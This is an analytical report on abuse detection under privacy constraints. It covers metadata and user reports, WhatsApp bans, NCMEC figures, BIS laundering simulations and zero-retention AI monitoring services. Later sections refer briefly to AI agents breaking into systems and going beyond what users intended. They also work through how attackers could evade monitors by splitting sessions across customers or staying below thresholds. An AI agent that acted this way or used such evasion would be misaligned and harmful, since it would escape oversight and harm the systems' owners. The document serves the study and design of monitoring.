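The other signals work only if the abuse makes an account behave unusually. Suppose one new account in 1,000 belongs to a spammer, and 80% of spammers but only 0.1% of other new users message more than 100 strangers on their first day. A rule that flags everyone who does this has a recall of 80% and a precision of about 44%. Among people who send one illegal photo to one willing friend but otherwise use the app like everyone else, the rule catches 0.1%, which is no better than flagging accounts at random.

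User reports work only if somebody notices the harm and objects to it. If each recipient of a scam message has a 1% chance of reporting it, 500 recipients will produce at least one report 99% of the time. If the only recipient wanted the message, there will probably be no report.

### WhatsApp's bans

WhatsApp can't read its users' messages, yet it bans tens of millions of accounts a month, often when nobody has recently reported them, according to Meta's *Scam Protection Center*. Reisinger (2019) gave a figure less than a tenth as large in *WhatsApp Bans 2 Million Fake or Abusive Accounts Each Month*.

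The Philadelphia Inquirer's *WhatsApp takes down 6.8 million accounts linked to criminal scam centers* (2025) covers bans from the first half of that year. According to Dawn (2025), a WhatsApp director told reporters that the company had disabled these accounts before the criminals could use them. An account that has never sent a message has no content to read, so WhatsApp presumably relied on registration details and links to other accounts.

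These counts don't measure recall, because nobody knows how many abusive accounts WhatsApp missed. They can also rise either because WhatsApp finds abusive accounts faster or because there are more of them. Suppose a gang keeps 100 accounts running and replaces each one as soon as WhatsApp bans it. If WhatsApp takes ten days to find an account, it bans 300 a month. If it takes one day, it bans 3,000. But it would also ban 3,000 a month if it still took ten days and the gang ran 1,000 accounts. The counts may also include innocent people's accounts.

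A large total can also hide a failure to detect one kind of crime. In 12 weeks from January 2026, WhatsApp banned over 9,400 Indian accounts linked to "digital arrest" scams, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *Over 9,400 WhatsApp Accounts Banned in India in 2026*. In these scams, callers typically pose as police and demand money. At 20 million bans a month, those accounts would make up less than 0.02% of all bans in the period, so missing every one of them would barely have changed the total.

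Meta also publishes how much of the harmful material it removes was found before anyone reported it. In 2025, it removed over 159 million scam adverts, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That percentage covers only the adverts Meta removed. If another 159 million ran unnoticed, Meta's recall would be 50% and the published figure would still be 92%.

### What online providers find useful

For *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Pfefferkorn (2022) surveyed online services about the methods they used against abuse. She sent the survey to 58 people connected with more than 50 companies and organisations, and analysed answers from 13 people at 11 of them, counting each respondent as a separate provider. Their services ranged from a link-sharing site with about 2,000 monthly users to WhatsApp, which then had about 2 billion.

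All 13 providers used reports from users or outsiders. Nine used metadata, and nine scanned content automatically. The nine that used metadata all looked at internet addresses, account names and how often an account acted, but only five of them looked at contact networks.

Pfefferkorn then asked which of three methods each provider found most useful for detecting 12 kinds of abuse. These are the results for eight of them:

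| Abuse | Content scanning | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Child sexual abuse imagery | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Grooming and other child exploitation | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Phishing and malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Bots and fake accounts | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Harassment | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 0 | 6 |

The remaining respondents didn't know, declined to answer or said the question didn't apply. User reports came first or tied for first in every category except child sexual abuse imagery. Part of the lead for user reports came from providers that didn't scan content. Among the nine providers that did, scanning also came first for phishing and malware, and metadata came first for bots.

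Providers rarely considered metadata the best detection method, but they still used it widely. All nine providers with metadata used it to look for spam and bots, and eight used it to look for child sexual abuse imagery, although none considered it the best method for that. Some used it to decide which accounts a person should review. Only one used it to look for self-harm, which makes sense because someone in distress may use a service much as they did before.

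Pfefferkorn didn't ask why abuse imagery was different, but she suggests that the scanning tools may be more mature or the material may be especially suited to scanning. Software can compare an image with a database of known illegal ones, and a match means the same thing in any conversation. A terrorist video, by contrast, could be propaganda or part of a news report.

Another possible reason is that some recipients want the images and won't report them. Pfefferkorn doubts this is the whole explanation. She cites a small study at Facebook in which people who shared such images without malicious intent, for example out of outrage, outnumbered malicious sharers three to one. Many of their recipients might have reported the images if they'd had a good way to do it. Of the 12 providers with in-app reporting tools, only eight let users report this kind of material.

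The survey is weak evidence of how well any method works. Pfefferkorn found most participants through professional contacts and didn't define "most useful", so respondents could have meant volume, accuracy or cost. Providers may also value user reports despite low precision. When Twitter let users in three countries report misinformation, only about 10% of reports were actionable.

Pfefferkorn predicted that encryption would reduce detection of child sexual abuse imagery the most, with a smaller effect on detection of grooming and most other abuse. Three events provide a partial test of this prediction: two interruptions to scanning in the EU, one of them before her survey, and Meta's later move to encryption.

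### When companies stopped scanning

The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects companies' reports of suspected child sexual exploitation through its CyberTipline. In December 2020, EU privacy rules began to prohibit messaging services from voluntarily scanning private messages for such exploitation, and Facebook paused its scanning in the EU. Reports concerning the EU fell about 58% until the EU enacted a temporary exemption, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*.

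Facebook still had metadata and user reports during the pause, but these evidently didn't make up for the loss. The 58% is a fall in reports, though, and one widely shared image can generate many of them, so the share of offenders who escaped detection could have been higher or lower than 58%.

The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, and this time the effect is disputed. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reports that German federal police were still receiving over 10,000 tips a month in June and that the lapse had made no difference. The EPP Group, the largest political group in the European Parliament, claimed that companies were missing up to 55,000 reports a day.

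The EPP Group's figure is hard to believe. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports worldwide in 2025, or about 58,000 a day, according to *The Work Never Stops* (NCMEC, 2026). The EU would have to account for nearly all of them for the figure to be right, unless the group was counting something else, such as individual images.

The German figure doesn't show that scanning is useless either, because some companies may have kept scanning despite the lapse, and some tips may have come from services that never needed the exemption. Without knowing which companies stopped, we can't tell how much the lapse reduced detection.

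EU governments restored the exemption on 23 July 2026, and it now runs until 3 April 2028. Amendments that the European Parliament adopted on 9 July exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. The exemption therefore does not cover messages on WhatsApp and Signal, as Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) explains. Negotiations on a permanent law continue.

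### When Meta encrypted its messages

Facebook began introducing end-to-end encryption in December 2023. Reports to NCMEC then fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, according to the advocacy group Fight the New Drug. However, NCMEC had also asked companies to bundle related reports, so that one viral image would no longer produce thousands of separate ones.

NCMEC counted the incidents inside the bundles to compare the two years fairly. According to the NZ Herald, it counted 29.2 million for 2024.

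| Part of the fall from 2023 to 2024 | Size |
|---|---:|
| Change in reporting method | 8.7 million |
| Fewer incidents reported | 7.0 million |
| Total | 15.7 million |

Bundling therefore accounted for more than half of the apparent fall. The rest was a drop of 7 million reported incidents, or 19%, and Meta accounted for 6.9 million of that drop, according to IBTimes UK. Meta's own reports must have fallen by more than 19%, because the total includes companies whose numbers hardly changed.

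NCMEC told a US Senate committee that Facebook's encryption was the "likeliest factor". The timing and the concentration in one company fit this explanation, but Meta could have changed its detection in other ways that year.

The small recovery to 21.3 million reports in 2025 could have happened without any improvement in detecting images, because companies now have to report more kinds of abuse. NCMEC notes that the REPORT Act of 2024 requires them to report online enticement and child sex trafficking as well as abuse imagery. Trafficking reports rose by 323%.

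Meta sent nearly 11 million of the 2025 reports, more than any other company, according to The Washington Times (2026). In a letter to US senator Chuck Grassley, Meta argued that its high numbers reflect its investment in detection and don't mean abuse is worse on its apps. By the same reasoning, the fall in reports after encryption doesn't mean abuse fell.

Both the 2020 pause and Meta's encryption suggest that content-blind signals can't replace scanning for abuse imagery, which fits Pfefferkorn's survey. They don't test her prediction that detection of other kinds of abuse would suffer less, because NCMEC's totals cover only child exploitation.

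### Finding money launderers with few details

A bank can add up one customer's cash deposits, but money launderers often move funds through several banks, none of which sees the whole chain. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, has run two projects on this problem. Both used synthetic data, so researchers knew which accounts were illicit and could measure recall, which they could not do with real payments.

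The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses through 29 financial institutions in six countries. The records gave the sender, recipient, amount, time, payment method, countries and institutions. Researchers added laundering schemes that passed money through layers of accounts or split it to stay below reporting thresholds, and tested how many launderers different detection arrangements could find.

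| Arrangement | Launderers found |
|---|---:|
| Each institution alone, using fixed rules | up to 25% |
| Each institution alone, using machine learning | over 50% |
| Protected data pooled within each country | about 60% |
| The same, with countries training a model together | about 70% |
| Protected data pooled across borders | about 75% |
| Unprotected data pooled across borders | about 80% |

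The project's headline result is that protected, pooled data can reveal three times as many launderers, but that comparison changes the software as well as the data. Institutions could get more than a twofold improvement without sharing data by replacing their fixed rules with machine learning. Pooling then raised recall from over 50% to about 75%, still a substantial gain.

Protecting the data lowered detection performance by only about five percentage points. The researchers encrypted account identifiers so that calculations could still be run on them, and added random noise to the details of each transaction. They had hoped to encrypt everything, but the encrypted files were too large to process.

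They also tried federated learning, in which each institution keeps its data, trains a model on its own records and shares only the changes to the model. This cut false alarms by about 40% compared with fixed rules, no more than machine learning at each institution separately did. Pooling protected data across borders cut them by about 80%. Federated learning could also miss the connections between launderers, because no institution saw the others' transactions.

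*Project Hertha* (2025), by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, tested how much a payment system could find from even fewer details. Its synthetic data covered 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions over a year. The payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and pseudonyms for the sender and recipient. Each bank had full information about its own customers but none about other banks' customers.

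| Illicit accounts found | Known schemes | New schemes | All schemes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Banks alone | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| Payment system alone | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Banks using the payment system's risk scores | 57% | 41% | 49% |

The payment system did nearly as well as the banks at finding illicit accounts, with far less information about each customer. Together they found 12% more illicit accounts than the banks alone, a gain of five percentage points. The gain was larger for new schemes and for schemes that used many accounts at different banks. The payment system was much less useful when launderers used few accounts or mixed in cash.

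About 1% of the accounts were illicit, and each method flagged 1% of accounts, so precision was roughly equal to recall. Even with the best method, about half of the flags were wrong. If only one account in 10,000 were illicit, fewer than 1% of that method's flags would be correct at the same recall and false-positive rate.

These results also depended on having examples of confirmed crimes. Using the payment system's data, models trained on such examples found 39% of illicit accounts, while models that only looked for unusual behaviour found 6%. Banks normally confirm cases by investigating customers, using records that the payment system doesn't have. A detector that can't see content may therefore need someone else to examine fuller records first. An AI provider that never reads transcripts would have to get its examples from customers, victims or other companies.

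Synthetic data probably makes the results look better than they would be in practice. Experts designed the laundering schemes in Hertha, including the ones that were new to the models, and real criminals may do things the experts didn't think of. In Aurora, every scheme finished within 14 days and no records had missing fields.

### Which traces AI misuse leaves

Some misuse of AI services looks much like spam or payment fraud from the outside, while other kinds may look like nothing at all.

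| Harm | Trace outside the content | Who could report it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing scam messages in bulk | Many similar-sized requests from linked accounts | Recipients of the messages |
| Account farming (opening accounts in bulk to use or sell) | Shared devices, addresses or payment cards | Someone offered an account |
| Use of stolen credentials | A sudden change in location, hours or spending | The account's owner |
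| A break-in by an AI agent | Unexpected network connections | The owner of the system |
| One request for dangerous knowledge | Probably none | Usually nobody |

AI providers can't simply copy a messaging app's rules, because hundreds of messages an hour are suspicious from a new WhatsApp account but ordinary from a company whose software calls a model automatically. A provider would do better to compare each customer with its own past use or with similar customers. Even then, as with Azure's pattern score, one scammer could go unnoticed among a business customer's thousands of users.

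User reports are also harder for AI services to obtain. On a messaging app, the victim of a scam is in the conversation and can report it. On an AI service, the scammer is usually the only person in the conversation, and victims who receive the text elsewhere may not know that a model wrote it.

Companies can partly solve this by sharing what they know. In 2025, WhatsApp, Meta and OpenAI worked together against a scam network in Cambodia, according to IT Pulse. The network used ChatGPT to write messages that directed people to WhatsApp. It then moved those people to Telegram, where it gave them the task of liking TikTok videos before pressing them to pay into cryptocurrency accounts. A victim's complaint to WhatsApp could help OpenAI find an account whose activity had not looked unusual by itself.

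Misbehaviour by an agent often has a victim too, but the victim may not notice, as Claude's break-ins showed.

A single request for dangerous knowledge is even harder to detect without reading it. As with an exchange of illegal images between willing people, nobody involved is likely to report it. The person asking could have an old account, a valid payment card and a normal pattern of use. If they later buy ingredients or equipment, the seller may have a useful record but will not know what they asked the model.

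## Automated classifiers that read everything and disclose little

When a request for dangerous knowledge comes from an ordinary-looking account, a person or a piece of software usually has to read it to recognise it. Many business customers will let software read their text as long as the provider's staff cannot. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built services that work this way, where people outside the customer's organisation see at most a short alert.

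Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk from OpenAI's Private Stack team, rejects the assumption that safety requires broad visibility into users' data, and argues that encryption and related technologies can improve safety and privacy together. Taken to its limit, this means that privacy need not cost any detection at all. That would follow if four premises held:

- The classifier sees everything it needs, including earlier sessions.
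- The provider can find the classifier's mistakes without people reading transcripts.
- Whoever receives a flag acts on it.
- Customers can verify the limits on who sees their text.

If customers can't verify the limits, the classifier may still catch as much harm, but their privacy depends on the provider's word.

### Checking one request at a time

Under ordinary zero data retention (ZDR), a classifier can block an answer or raise a flag before the provider discards the text. ZDR covers customers' content, but OpenAI lists classifier outputs separately, as metadata derived from that content. A provider could therefore keep scores after discarding the text and add them up over time.

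A classifier of this kind sees the earlier part of a long conversation, because each new request normally contains it, but it doesn't see the user's other conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example that somebody might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

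### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026 to cover such cases. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective, reports that OpenAI began rolling it out to API customers in phases on 22 September, and describes its setup guide for customers.

OpenAI's usual classifiers still check each request. When a classifier refers an interaction for further analysis, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is stored, but no copy of the record itself. If the customer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI cannot decrypt the record with its own key alone.

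Automated systems can then examine related records together. If they find a risk, OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert and can investigate using its own records. Customers who appeal can choose to share the relevant text with OpenAI.

In another version, called Private Retention, OpenAI stores the encrypted text on its own infrastructure, and staff cannot review it unless the law requires them to. OpenAI can impose this version on specific customers for specific models. The company promised to publish a technical white paper on the system in September, and its documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper for details of Private Retention.

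### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026 as an alternative to its 30-day retention rule. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the service was in public beta by late November. Customers can use it with models they buy directly from Anthropic or through Amazon or Google, and support for Microsoft's cloud is due to follow.

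Prompts and outputs go into storage that the customer controls, under the customer's keys, and neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended. When the systems find a worrying pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from its storage or feed into its existing alert software. The case contains no prompts or responses.

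When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed service, Amazon or Google operates the safeguards and the data never leaves that company's environment. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, according to Anthropic, so a customer could presumably use its own storage and still allow human review. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data.

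The table compares the three arrangements, with all of Anthropic's privacy options turned on.

| | Ordinary ZDR | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept after the request | None | Referred and sampled requests, in the customer's storage | A rolling window of traffic, in the customer's storage |
| Who can unlock it | Nobody | OpenAI's software, with the customer's key as well as its own | Automated monitoring and people the customer authorises |
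| What the provider's staff see | The type of activity flagged | Category and severity | No content |
| Who investigates | Mainly the customer | The customer, while OpenAI decides on penalties | The customer |

Neither company's announcement gives a recall or false-positive rate for its new service. To directly test the claim that the service catches as much as ordinary monitoring with human review, a company would have to run both on the same traffic and compare the results.

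### How much history the classifier gets

Both services give the classifier more history than ordinary ZDR does, but Private Safety Processing appears to store only part of it. In the earlier example, a monitor could recognise a campaign of ten sessions only by seeing at least five of them together. If the first classifier refers 20% of such sessions and the sampling policy picks up 5% of the rest, the system stores 24% of them. Assuming each session is stored independently, the chance that the system stores at least five is about 7%.

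OpenAI could reply that the first classifier can refer many more sessions when no person has to read them. If the system stored half of the sessions, the chance would rise to 62%, but OpenAI would need more computing and the customer would need more storage. Storing everything in the window, as EFS seems to do, removes this loss, though a campaign can still last longer than the window.

Boundaries between customers are harder to overcome. Anthropic says some misuse involves credentials stolen from business customers, and an attacker with credentials from five companies could leave a fifth of the evidence with each. In the earlier example, a monitor that added up 25 suspicion scores caught 57% of campaigns while flagging 1% of harmless groups. If the 25 sessions are split evenly among five customers and the monitor examines each customer separately, it catches about 18% of campaigns at the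 same overall false-positive rate.

It is unclear whether the new services can link evidence across customers. Both companies want to detect activity that spans accounts, but those accounts may all belong to one organisation. OpenAI could look for alerts of the same category at several customers, although a label such as "cyber, high severity" is a poor basis for linking them. Fingerprints like BinaryShield's would work better, but customers would have to let something derived from their text leave their control. With EFS, an attacker who used Claude through both Amazon and Google would leave traces with two operators.

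### Finding mistakes without reading transcripts

Besides deciding whether a flag is correct, human reviewers hear appeals, supply corrected examples for retraining the classifier, and sometimes notice a kind of harm that nobody had defined.

Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. The first example of a monitor's hits and misses, in which 90 of 1,090 flags were correct, can illustrate why. Suppose an automated reviewer settles all but 109 of those flags, and 30 of the 109 are correct. Human reviewers could settle most of the remainder. Without them, the provider can either dismiss all 109 flags and lose a third of the real cases flagged, or uphold them all and treat 79 harmless transcripts as misuse. A better model would leave fewer uncertain cases, but those would probably be the hardest.

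A provider can measure some of a classifier's errors without reading any customer's text by planting known harmful transcripts in test accounts and counting how many the classifier flags. If it flags 95 of 100, its recall for that kind of transcript is probably between 89% and 98%. But the result only covers harms the testers thought of, written in the way they imagined.

False flags are harder to measure, because the customer has the evidence. Suppose a provider sends 1,000 alerts, and customers successfully appeal 400. The other 600 might all be correct, or they might all be wrong and the customers didn't bother to appeal, so precision could be anything from zero to 60%. The provider could narrow this range by asking customers to mark every alert as right or wrong, which would disclose very little. Most honest customers would have a reason to cooperate, since accurate alerts save them work.

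Anthropic can't retrain a classifier on verdicts alone, and it doesn't use text from EFS to train its models or classifiers, so the classifier can't learn directly from its mistakes on that traffic. Anthropic can still train it on invented transcripts, consumer chats it has permission to use, and examples that businesses volunteer, but these may not resemble the work of an agent inside a bank. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of consumer chats might wrongly flag 2% of sessions at a company that tests computer security, and Anthropic's staff would have no text to examine to find out why.

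Appeals raise a similar problem. OpenAI lets customers support an appeal by sharing text, but a law firm may have no right to share the privileged document that would clear it. Customers with the strongest reasons to refuse human review may therefore be the least able to contest a wrong decision. Tetali lists appeals among the unsolved challenges of these systems.

The largest loss may be the ability to discover new harms, because a system that reports only fixed categories has no category for something its designers never considered. When Anthropic found the network of accounts writing keywords for search-engine spam, software had grouped the accounts, but people had to work out what the accounts were doing and whether it mattered.

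EFS does have an advantage over ordinary ZDR here. If Anthropic learns about a new harm elsewhere, it could add a category and have the software search the stored window of business traffic. It might learn about the harm from a victim or from consumer chats, where it can still read flagged text. But if a harm arises only when agents work inside business customers' own systems, Anthropic's staff may never see an example. The customers' employees might, but they have no obvious reason to tell Anthropic.

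### Who acts on a flag

Under EFS, only the customer acts on flags. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated company's security team now has to staff the alert queue itself. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia likewise says of OpenAI's system that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it.

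The customer's staff can be better reviewers than the provider's. They know whether the company had ordered a security test that day, which employee was on leave, and what an agent had permission to change. They can also read the full text in their own storage, and they usually want to know if an agent has misbehaved.

Customers' security teams will have much less practice than a central review team, though. Suppose 1,000 customers each receive 20 alerts a year, and 200 of the 20,000 alerts are correct, all of them at 40 customers. A central team would see 200 real cases a year and learn what they look like. At each of the other 960 customers, the security team would see only 20 false alarms. If a real case arrived the next year, the team might well dismiss it, much as Axelsson expected security staff to do after too many false alarms.

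A provider could reduce this problem by sending only its most certain alerts, but it would then miss more harm. It could also make its alerts more informative. To check a Safety Case, an analyst has to find the relevant text in the company's storage. Large banks have people and software for this work, but a small software company that uses the same model may have nobody assigned to it.

### When the customer is the offender

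Suppose a criminal group sets up a company, obtains zero data retention and uses a model to plan break-ins. If the monitor detects the pattern and alerts only the customer, it warns only the offenders. The same can happen on a smaller scale if the person who handles a company's alerts is misusing the model.

Providers still have some protection. Classifiers that check individual requests can block the most obviously harmful ones, and both companies restrict their new services to eligible customers, which may keep out some fraudulent companies. A large bank is unlikely to be a front for hackers, so most misuse there probably involves a rogue employee or a thief with stolen credentials, and in those cases the bank is the right recipient.

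OpenAI's design handles an offending customer better, because OpenAI also learns the category and severity of each alert and can impose a penalty. But it has to decide without seeing the text. In the earlier example of 1,000 customers who request security scans, 10 were scanning other people's systems. If all 1,000 produced the same alert, OpenAI could ask each one to share its records. Suppose 80% of the honest customers agree but only 10% of the offenders do. Then 207 customers would refuse, including 9 offenders. A refusal raises the probability of misuse from 1% to about 4%, so suspending everyone who refused would punish 22 honest customers for every offender.

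OpenAI can still use human review in the most serious cases, under a provision called Safety Retention. It can withdraw ZDR from a specific customer for specific models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers detect as a possible violation, and its staff may read it. But OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing. A guilty customer could then leave, which would end the misuse on OpenAI's service but give investigators little evidence.

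Narrow alerts are probably not always enough to act on, since OpenAI would otherwise have little need for Safety Retention. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe a comparable procedure, although a banking group that helped design EFS mentions discussing the conditions under which a person may look.

### Apple's threshold

Apple proposed a system in August 2021 that would have disclosed even less. It was meant to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos people uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. A phone would calculate a fingerprint of each photo and upload an encrypted voucher with the photo. Apple could open the vouchers for matching photos only after an account had passed a set number of matches. An employee would then check the images before Apple reported the account.

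The threshold relied on secret sharing, a way to split a decryption key into pieces that are useless until someone has enough of them. For a threshold of two, the phone chooses a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the key K. Each match gives Apple one point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a single match reveals nothing about K, while two points fix the line and therefore the key. For a threshold of t, the phone replaces the line with a random curve

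f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹

With t points, Apple can solve for K. With t − 1, every value of K is still possible. (Real systems do this arithmetic with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, so that every value is also equally likely.)

A threshold protects people from occasional false matches. If an account holds 20,000 innocent photos, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is about 18%. With a threshold of five matches, the chance that Apple could open anything is about 1 in 440,000, provided the false matches are independent. But somebody with four known images would escape detection, as would somebody with any number of images missing from the database.

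An AI provider could keep its monitor's flags hidden from everyone until an account had at least five. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an innocent user with 1,000 transcripts a month would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag but only a 0.4% chance of at least five. An innocent business with 10,000 transcripts a month would have a 97% chance of at least five, so the provider would need to adjust the threshold for heavy use. Thresholds suit harms that leave repeated evidence, such as fraud, but a person who made a single request for dangerous knowledge would never reach five flags.

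Critics of Apple's design worried more about what a government could make Apple search for than about how much Apple would see. The software would match any fingerprint in the database, so a government might demand that Apple add political material, and users couldn't inspect the images behind the fingerprints. Critics also objected that the search ran partly on people's own phones. Researchers showed that they could construct unrelated images with matching fingerprints. Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022.

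### Proving what the monitor looks for

The same worry applies to AI monitoring. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a 2026 paper, argues that companies could turn safety monitoring into surveillance and that the people they monitor have no technical way to tell. It proposes using a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that prevents its operator from reading the data it processes and can prove which code it ran.

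The proof is called attestation. In a typical system, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the code it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Before sending any data, a customer can check that this fingerprint matches the published code. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* explains that such hardware also prevents unauthorised changes to the code while it runs, which lets a company enforce limits on what the data is used for.

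In Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring, the AI company and its customer first sign a plan that lists what the monitor may look for. An open-source language model then classifies the customer's text inside the trusted hardware. The model evaluates only the questions in the plan, and neither side can change the plan without a new signature from the other. The AI company receives the monitoring results that the plan allows. A customer with ZDR could therefore check that the company was looking only for cyberattacks, for example.

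This directly answers the objection about scope that troubled Apple, but it can make detection slower or weaker. If a new kind of attack appears, the company needs every customer's signature before it can look for the attack, and an offending customer has no reason to sign. The company could refuse service to anyone who doesn't sign, though honest customers may need weeks to get legal approval. Offenders could also study an open-source classifier, which may be less capable than a model the company keeps private. Even with proof that the right code ran, the classifier may fail to recognise harm.

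Routine maintenance also gets harder, because every update to the code changes its fingerprint and somebody has to check and approve the new version. Tetali names software updates and incidents as open challenges. Anthropic regularly changed the filters on its internal monitoring, and a system that needed outside approval for each change would improve more slowly.

The guarantee also covers only the monitor. The main AI model has to read the customer's prompt too, and its operator could in principle copy the text unless that model runs in similar hardware. Apple, Google and Meta already run some AI services in such protected environments. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these environments improve privacy, but less than end-to-end encryption does, because users still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, outside network operators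 and the systems that monitor for abuse.

Customers of the two commercial services had less information for judging them when the companies announced them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an August 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the monitoring software must unlock and read the text wherever it is stored. A promise that employees cannot see the data therefore does not rule out access by the company's systems. According to the article, neither company had published an independent audit or its specific criteria for calling something unsafe, and neither had said whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a case against the AI company.

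A customer who holds the key to stored records can withdraw it to stop the provider's software from reading them, and audit logs can show when the software opened them. Neither the key nor the logs show what the software searched for while it had access. Gogia thinks the architecture of OpenAI's system is entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying it.

Outside assessors could provide some of the missing evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. If their work extends to Private Safety Processing, they could plant a known campaign in a consenting customer's account to see whether the system detects it, then try to read the stored records with an ordinary employee's access.
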